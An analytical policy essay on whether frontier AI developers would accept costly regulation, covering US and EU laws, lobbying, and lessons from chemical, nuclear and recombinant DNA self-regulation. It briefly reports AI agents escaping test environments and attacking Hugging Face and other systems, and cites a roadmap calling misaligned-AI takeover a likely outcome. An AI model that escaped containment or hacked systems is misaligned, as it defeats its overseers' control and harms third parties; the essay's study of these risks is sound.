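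Anthropic supported all three laws, according to Amodei. OpenAI was slower to support binding rules. In an August 2025 letter, it urged California to avoid duplicating the requirements of other democratic governments (OpenAI, 2025). A year later it asked the state to add rules to SB 53 to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). It made this request about a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it badly needed to look responsible. New rules can also protect a large company from smaller rivals that struggle to afford compliance. Even so, a company determined to resist regulation would have little reason to ask for more of it.

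Support for these laws is only weak evidence that developers would accept a costly constraint. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what the industry already did became law.

### The federal review of new models

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which the government would examine the most advanced models before release. President Trump canceled the May 21 signing because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version on June 2 without a ceremony. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the signed version gives the government up to 30 days to check a model for national security risks, and that developers can choose whether to take part.

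Some people in the industry had expected a longer review. O'Brien suggests that a longer one might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry, but names no company that pressed for 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. They gave up nothing by doing so, since each could still decline to submit a model. Submitting a model and holding it back for the full 30 days would be much better evidence that a developer is willing to accept constraints.

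### One federal bill with two names

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), and covered subjects far from frontier safety, such as AI lessons in schools. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as developed within the same framework.

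The two texts differ most on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought this clause made it harmful overall. He also objected that the draft might not require a developer to do anything if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

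The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would override state rules only on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

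OpenAI moved toward this bill in September. In a post quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessment and incident reporting. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also wanted evaluation "gates" that a model would have to pass before release. These gates would be a costly constraint, because a developer could not sell a model that failed. Lehane then endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside audits.

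This endorsement means less if OpenAI expected the bill to fail, because a company can safely support a strict law that it believes Congress will reject. The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as still pending in one of them. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". Some of the resistance is unrelated to developers. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and many Democrats distrust it too. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress in private as well as in public while senators negotiated a separate safety bill, which suggests that it wanted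 more than publicity.

### Anthropic's public call and private draft

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in public. In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei argued that laws requiring only disclosure were no longer enough, and that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. If a model failed, the government should be able to block its release or withdraw it. He also wanted this power limited to the four dangers and protected against political favoritism.

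In the following months, Anthropic circulated a draft bill among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. The table compares the draft with the essay and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Amodei's June essay | FRONTIER Act | Leaked Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | The Secretary of Commerce, by an order that courts can review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
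| What justifies stopping it | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Private bodies with a government license | Private bodies that register and certify themselves |
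| Who can tighten the rules later | Amodei expects that stricter measures may become necessary | The Commerce Department, within limits | Only Congress |

The draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. Its numerical thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and Stanciuc (2026) traces them to California law in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The thresholds are so high that the Hugging Face attack, which caused no reported deaths and no reported damage near $1 billion, would not itself have met either standard. The government would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

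Critics objected more to the procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision later. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding of danger. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to win in court before anything stopped, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

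The draft's limits on state law made this worse. Both bills would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety laws. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make court orders restricting frontier development harder to get than they are now. Bullock objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research.

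Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that it translated some of Anthropic's public proposals into legal language because lawmakers had asked to see them, and that it left out other things the company wanted. He argued that the power to stop a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but the standard should not be so high that nobody can use the power when it is needed. He promised to revise the preemption clause to give states a role, for example in setting standards for evaluators, and said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

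Mowshowitz was not satisfied with the procedure. Cimino had compared it to emergency action over workplace and chemical hazards, and Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI could never be undone. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason to fear abuse. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and in June the government had abruptly restricted its newest model. Amodei's essay had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, so the draft does not contradict it outright. But the essay compared AI to aircraft, and an aviation regulator can ground a plane without first winning a lawsuit. The draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic would settle for, because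 the company did not write it for the public, though it may also reflect a guess about what Congress would pass. Amodei's legislative outline of late November came closer to the critics' position, since it would let the government block risky training and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Election spending

Donors connected to the developers have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Political groups focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of these groups belong to two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

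Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have also given large sums. The rival network, Public First, favors stricter rules and, according to Stan, gets substantial support from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

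The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge puts the networks' spending in all the primaries at $50.7 million, more than 40% of it on this race.

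Brockman's donations are in tension with OpenAI's official position. In Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company praised New York, California and Illinois for moving the country toward a common safety baseline. But Leading the Future, a network that OpenAI's president helps fund, spent millions against one of the legislators responsible. The donations are the Brockmans' own and do not bind OpenAI. The company could also prefer a single national rulebook and still want it to be strict, though Leading the Future has asked for a light one.

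These campaigns cost little compared with the rules at stake. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $79 million about every ten hours. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer of that size 1% of one quarter's revenue, or about $168 million. The developer could spend twice as much as all AI groups combined spent in the whole election and still not lose money if it defeated the rule. Planners should therefore expect heavy spending against any rule that actually slows developers down, even though the laws passed so far have provoked relatively little.

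This spending has not produced clear victories, however. Most of the Republicans whom either side supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate whom Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support, its largest effort in a competitive general election race. Stan reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end, and that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks became cautious after the New York primary, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

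### Opposing a bad rule or any rule

Developers give several reasons for opposing particular bills, some of them good. The most common is that fifty states could impose fifty sets of rules, so a company that trains one model for the whole country might have to write a different report for each state without making anyone safer. Another is that a law can come too early. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Other critics worry about political abuse. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that even the voluntary June review could let officials "weaponize" the policy against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

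A company that opposes all regulation can use the same arguments. One way to tell whether a company means them is to see what it does when its objection no longer applies. OpenAI said that Congress rather than California should regulate frontier models, and two years later it endorsed parts of a bill in Congress. This is modest evidence that its objection was sincere. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had endorsed the emergency power to stop a model, which could hurt the company far more than an audit.

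Another test is whether a company applies its objection consistently. OpenAI has also supported a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that its representative warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" while testifying for the bill. But the bill would itself add to such a patchwork, even though it protects developers. In OpenAI's defense, the bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law, and the representative also called for a national framework.

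Anthropic responded to the call for binding regulation with a counterproposal that included mandatory evaluation, security duties and a way to stop a model, so it does not oppose every rule. But it made the power to stop a model, the most expensive of these provisions, the hardest to use. State legislators also dropped expensive provisions: shutdown requirements and, in two states, compulsory audits. Developers' support for laws that require them to publish documents is weak evidence that they would support a law that can halt training.

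### What California's law requires

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a sufficiently large model must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If the framework requires certain safeguards for a model with certain abilities, releasing that model without them breaks the law. California's attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

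Under SB 53, the developer still decides what goes in its framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, and the law did not prevent this. Nothing suggests that the law caused the change, which the company had been discussing for a year. But because the law penalizes developers for breaking promises and not for failing to make them, it gives every developer a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely.

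xAI shows how little may be enough. Bullock writes that the company complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions in general terms, although Musk often warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Bullock sees no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors under this law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

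In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The company denied any violation and said that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work alone for long periods. The group could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce the framework requirement. The experts who told Fortune that OpenAI lacked required safeguards before the Hugging Face attack raised a similar issue, because if they were right, the company may have broken the law as well as its own framework.

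SB 53's penalty is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, and even a short delay to a frontier model could cost it far more. SB 53 therefore works mainly through publicity and large companies' reluctance to break the law. The FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, or about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. It would also make willful defiance a crime, which would probably frighten executives more.

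### An order to take a model offline

The clearest case of a developer facing a costly government order came on June 12, 2026. The Trump administration used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with cyber capabilities like those of Mythos. Bullock explains that Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so the order in practice required it to withdraw the model from the public.

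Anthropic took the model down. Tech Policy Press reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the order and that the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued over it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

This is good evidence for level 3, at least at Anthropic. The company withdrew a leading product at short notice under an order whose legal basis was doubtful. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks and affected access to a finished model, so it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Defying export controls can also bring criminal charges, so Anthropic's compliance is less surprising. The company has been more willing to fight when it had more at stake, as in its court case over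 the Pentagon's designation.

### Europe's code and its enforcement

The European Union has the broadest binding rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. To help companies meet them, the European Commission published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the law and show by other means that they do.

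OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act required. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

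These choices are a little more informative than the signatures on the White House accord, because the developers did not all make the same decision. Google signed even though it said the rules might slow AI in Europe, which looks like ordinary level 3 behavior. Meta's refusal is harder to classify. A company can decline an optional way of complying with the law and still comply, and the code may in fact have gone beyond the law. But Meta has opposed European technology rules for years, and it gave up the easiest way to reassure the regulator.

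For the first year, the Commission could not penalize these developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict a model's access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue. A fine imposed in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, because the company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

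The first serious test of how developers respond to binding rules may be close. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in the autumn how they test and contain their models. If the AI Act exempts research, as some lawyers think, it might not cover the tests in which the agents escaped.

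How the companies use that argument will be some evidence of their willingness to accept regulation. A developer could hand over its records and dispute only the legal point, which would be compatible with accepting regulation. It could also withhold records or keep its best models out of Europe. The investigations also carry a risk for regulators. Both companies attracted attention partly by disclosing their incidents, and other developers may disclose less if companies are fined heavily for incidents they disclosed but not for those they kept quiet.

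### Willingness that competition law blocks

Some developers may be willing to slow down together but afraid to arrange it because American antitrust law, according to Felstead's analysis, may forbid a joint pause even for safety. European law is somewhat more flexible, since it can exempt an agreement if the companies prove that its benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition.

Governments could remove much of this antitrust obstacle without forcing anyone to slow down. Congress could exempt agreements about the pace of AI development from antitrust law. The president can already approve voluntary agreements between companies in the interest of national defense under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The federal government used this law during the Covid-19 pandemic to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. The Justice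 Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, but customers or rivals could still sue.

Developers are free to ask for any of these. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even for a law that would restrict competition. A company that says antitrust law prevents it from pacing could publish the agreement it would sign, including a speed limit and a method of verification, and ask the government to approve it. Amodei has taken a step toward this by saying that some kinds of coordination need government support. If rivals joined him in requesting approval for a specific limit, that would be much better evidence of level 2 willingness than repeating that everyone should slow down.

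## What self-regulation in other industries shows

Even if governments let frontier developers agree on limits, the developers would still have to keep the agreement. Companies in other industries have faced this problem. In industry self-regulation, competing firms write common rules, usually through a trade association and often because an accident at one firm has hurt them all. American chemical makers and nuclear power companies each tried it after a disaster, with very different results. Biologists paused part of their research in 1974, before anything had gone wrong.

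### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

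The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes did not specify how much a firm had to achieve. For example, a firm could in principle meet one code's requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Firms graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for doing badly, partly because antitrust rules limit how far competitors can punish each other.

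King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions of 246 chemicals that plants report to the federal government and weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

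Member firms polluted more than comparable non-members when the program began. In the years that followed, they also improved more slowly. The difference in speed stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the data don't show that the program made members worse. They do give no sign that it made them better. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could point to real progress among its members even if the program had caused none of it. (Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.)

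One explanation is free-riding, in which a firm enjoys a shared benefit and leaves others to pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs one firm $10 million, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $4 million to each of the industry's ten firms. The industry gains $30 million overall, but the firm that pays loses $6 million, so every firm would prefer that another firm pay.

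Responsible Care also suffered from adverse selection, meaning that it attracted the firms least suited to it. Heavy polluters gained the most from joining because membership made them look like everyone else, and the association had no effective way to keep them out or force them to improve. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since careful and careless developers signed it on the same terms.

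Later research found better results on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Members may have done more about accidents than about pollution because an accident damages the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbors bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

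From 2005 the association required firms to get outside certification rather than grade themselves. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents. These results are a warning for plans that rely on outside auditors, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures demand very little.

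The program did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how other chemical firms' shares moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1%, and once the program began the loss was negligible. Members had opened their plants to local officials, and the association had spent millions on advertising. This weakens the case that a shared reputation will discipline an industry, because firms can repair the reputation without doing much to reduce the danger.

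### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how safety practices went from appalling to very good. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that each company licensed to run a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee".

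After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, another national commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to the commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and reviewing its findings. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other power companies for that one inspection, so they knew where to look for problems and could take good ideas back to their own companies.

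INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every site's result. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

A bad grade also cost money. The companies jointly owned Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered damage to their plants and charged less for well-graded sites. It expected its customers to belong to INPO. A company that left would have had to prove its oversight was equally good, and would probably have lost its cover. No company ever left INPO. But insurance alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that nuclear companies already had liability insurance from a different insurer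 when Three Mile Island happened.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees asleep. The owner responded poorly, INPO kept pressing, and its concerns prompted the regulator to order the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, the rest of the industry took INPO much more seriously.

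Nuclear plants had fewer emergency shutdowns over the following decades, and the oil spill commission reports that the industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every company belonged, leaving no non-members for comparison, and regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Still, the case for INPO is considerably stronger than the case for Responsible Care.

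Power companies behaved much better where inspectors visited every two years and a regulator was ready to act than they did with the toxic ash from their coal plants. They opposed regulation of the ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental regulator held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

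Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists join genes from different organisms, and in the early 1970s some researchers feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues in April 1974, and on July 26 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous: those involving animal tumor viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

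Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says it was "universally observed". It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and decided, over some strong objections, that the research should resume under strict safety guidelines.

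The pause is the closest of these cases to what many AI plans require, because researchers stopped work before anyone had been hurt and without a law. But they gave up little by stopping. They lost some months and perhaps the chance to publish first, and no company yet sold a product made with the technique. Some people already hoped to make money from it, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between those hopes and the safety concerns. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts the threats of regulation and the public outcry that Berg and his colleagues then faced, and says that Berg did not want to answer when asked if he regretted speaking out.

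Several things probably helped the pause hold. The list of experiments was short, and the planned conference gave scientists reason to expect the wait to end. Berg was asking others to give up the kind of work he had wanted to do himself. Cheating would also have been fairly pointless, because a scientist gains little from a discovery that must be kept secret. An AI developer, however, can use a secret model to write its code and train the next model.

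### Conditions that recur

Studies of other voluntary environmental programs have produced mixed results, partly because firms choose whether to join, which makes it hard to separate a program's effect from the kind of firm it attracts. Andrew King, who worked on both the pollution and the share price studies, finds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that they judge compliance clearly and impartially. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, credits INPO's success to peer pressure, the fragile public trust that all the companies shared, and a permanent threat of regulation.

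| Condition | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Nuclear power companies | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Weak so far |
| Inspection | Firms graded themselves | Teams including staff from other companies, every two years | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Penalties from the industry | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment before peers and higher premiums | None of any weight |
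| Threat of law | No regulator enforced the codes | A regulator could close the plant | Real in Europe, uncertain in the United States |

An accident at one frontier developer does not yet seem to hurt the others. Investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer with a reputation for safety might even win customers from a rival that has an accident. But this could change quickly. In the share price study, an accident at one chemical firm did little harm to the others before Bhopal and more than three times as much after it. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to damage the whole industry, and argues that developers should build something like INPO before one happens.

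Inspection has improved the most, but the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover the whole industry, and each company chose its own evaluators and terms. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while they are in use and rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Several of the technical checks it considers provide little assurance unless someone other than the developer vouches for them. The paper says an industry consortium with accredited laboratories and independent auditors could do better.

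The large developers could easily afford a body like INPO, whose budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. It would be harder to persuade them to let a rival's engineers look around. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for oil, the head of the federal offshore drilling regulator raised this problem, because drilling companies guard their technology more closely than nuclear plants do. The commission also warned against giving the job to the industry's lobbying group, whose safety standards had drifted toward levels that almost every company could easily meet. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the beginning of an AI equivalent of INPO but has "a very long way to go".

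The AI industry has almost no penalties of its own. Insurers have begun to cover small and medium-sized AI accidents, but this gives them little influence over catastrophic ones. Trout proposes that the government require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. That insurer could inspect the developers and set their premiums. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

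The threat of law seems to matter most. From 2004 to 2009, workers on offshore oil and gas rigs died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. Britain had required companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety, while the American industry had spent years resisting a similar rule. Conditions at sea also differ, so regulation may not explain the whole gap, but knowing where a company was drilling would still have helped a planner predict how safely it would drill.

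AI developers face a stronger threat of law in Europe than in the United States, where the FRONTIER Act is still pending. If it passed, its licensed evaluators would have much the same relationship with the Commerce Department as INPO has with the nuclear regulator.

### Where the comparison breaks

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Five large American companies should find it easier to watch each other than 26 power companies did, or the well over 100 chemical firms in Responsible Care. A small group is also more likely to have a member that cares enough about the shared benefit to contribute more than its share, as Anthropic perhaps does with its evaluators.

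A much bigger disadvantage for AI self-regulation is how much a developer could gain by beating its rivals. King and Lenox mention that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a company that spent an extra month on repairs did not have to fear that a rival would take over the industry. INPO also asked for things that partly paid for themselves, since a well-run reactor breaks down less often. It never asked its members to stop building better reactors while others caught up on safety. INPO is therefore good evidence that companies will accept strict inspection backed by a regulator, but not that they will give up a lead over their rivals.

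American nuclear plants did not compete with Chinese ones for customers. If American AI developers formed an institute like INPO, it would not put peer pressure on DeepSeek or Alibaba, and its members could blame foreign competition whenever a rule became expensive. Scientists in different countries did observe the biologists' pause, but they were not competing for a market worth trillions of dollars.

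AI developers may also have too little time. The dismissals at Peach Bottom came more than eight years after INPO was founded. INPO inspected each site every two years, which suited reactors that changed slowly. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

Planners also can't count on a disaster to keep companies careful. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry promised significant funding for research on cleaning up spills. The oil spill commission found that companies soon forgot the promise, and they were badly unprepared when the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010.

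## Which plans still work if developers defect

A planner can't know in advance which developer will keep its word, but can work out what happens to a plan when one doesn't. Developers can defect in at least four ways:

1. One capable developer never signs up.
2. A developer signs up and then breaks the rule in secret.
3. The leading developer openly drops the rule, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.
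4. Every developer races.

A plan can still work after one of these failures but not another. For example, a law applies to a company that never agreed to it, but does little about a violation that nobody finds. Even a plan that fails may leave something useful, such as inspectors who still know what the companies are building.

### Restraint by one company

A plan that relies on one company's restraint can start even if no other company joins. But rivals that don't join keep building their own models, so the plan reduces only the risk from the restrained company's models.

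A responsible company can do more if it is ahead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes working notes for AI 2040, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The plan is for a case in which a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and its leaders would slow down for several months. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety work. It then pauses, spends most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy, and lets the AI manage further development. According to the notes, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, because the company has so little time.

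If a rival that never signed the agreement is ahead, the careful company has no lead time to use for safety work. If the careful company is ahead but abandons its commitments, little of the plan's benefit remains except the safety research the company has already published. Outsiders would struggle to notice a secret breach unless evaluators or staff reported it.

The company could also keep pausing after its lead ran out and let its rivals overtake it. That would free all its computing power for safety research and show governments that it took the danger seriously. According to the notes, this is politically unlikely inside a company because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. The plan therefore depends most on the company's willingness to pause just when a rival is about to overtake it. A law that fixed the length of the pause could remove the need for that willingness, but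 then the company would no longer be acting alone.

### Agreements among companies

A single developer can stop a conditional agreement from taking effect. If all five large American developers must sign, one refusal leaves the other four free to race. The four could go ahead without the fifth, but the fifth would then gain on all of them.

Embedded evaluators could catch a signatory that cheated if every signatory, not only Anthropic and OpenAI, admitted them and let them see unreleased models. The other signatories would also need a way to punish the cheater, which antitrust law makes risky.

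If the leader openly leaves a conditional pause, the other companies are no longer bound by it. Requiring signatories to give notice before they resume work, for instance 90 days, would give governments time to decide whether to step in. The companies might still share tests and incident reports after the pause ended, because sharing them is a small burden. But a government would have to be able to stop companies that refused to join or chose to leave, because no one else outside the group has that power.

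### National law with inspectors

A national law applies to domestic companies whether or not they agree to it, and the leading company can't simply opt out. If a regulator can block models, a company that objects must hide its work, win in court, persuade legislators to change the law, or leave the country. Leaving would be slow for a company that depends on enormous data centers.

The law has to cover companies' internal use of their models, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but California's SB 53 gives the state no power to stop it.

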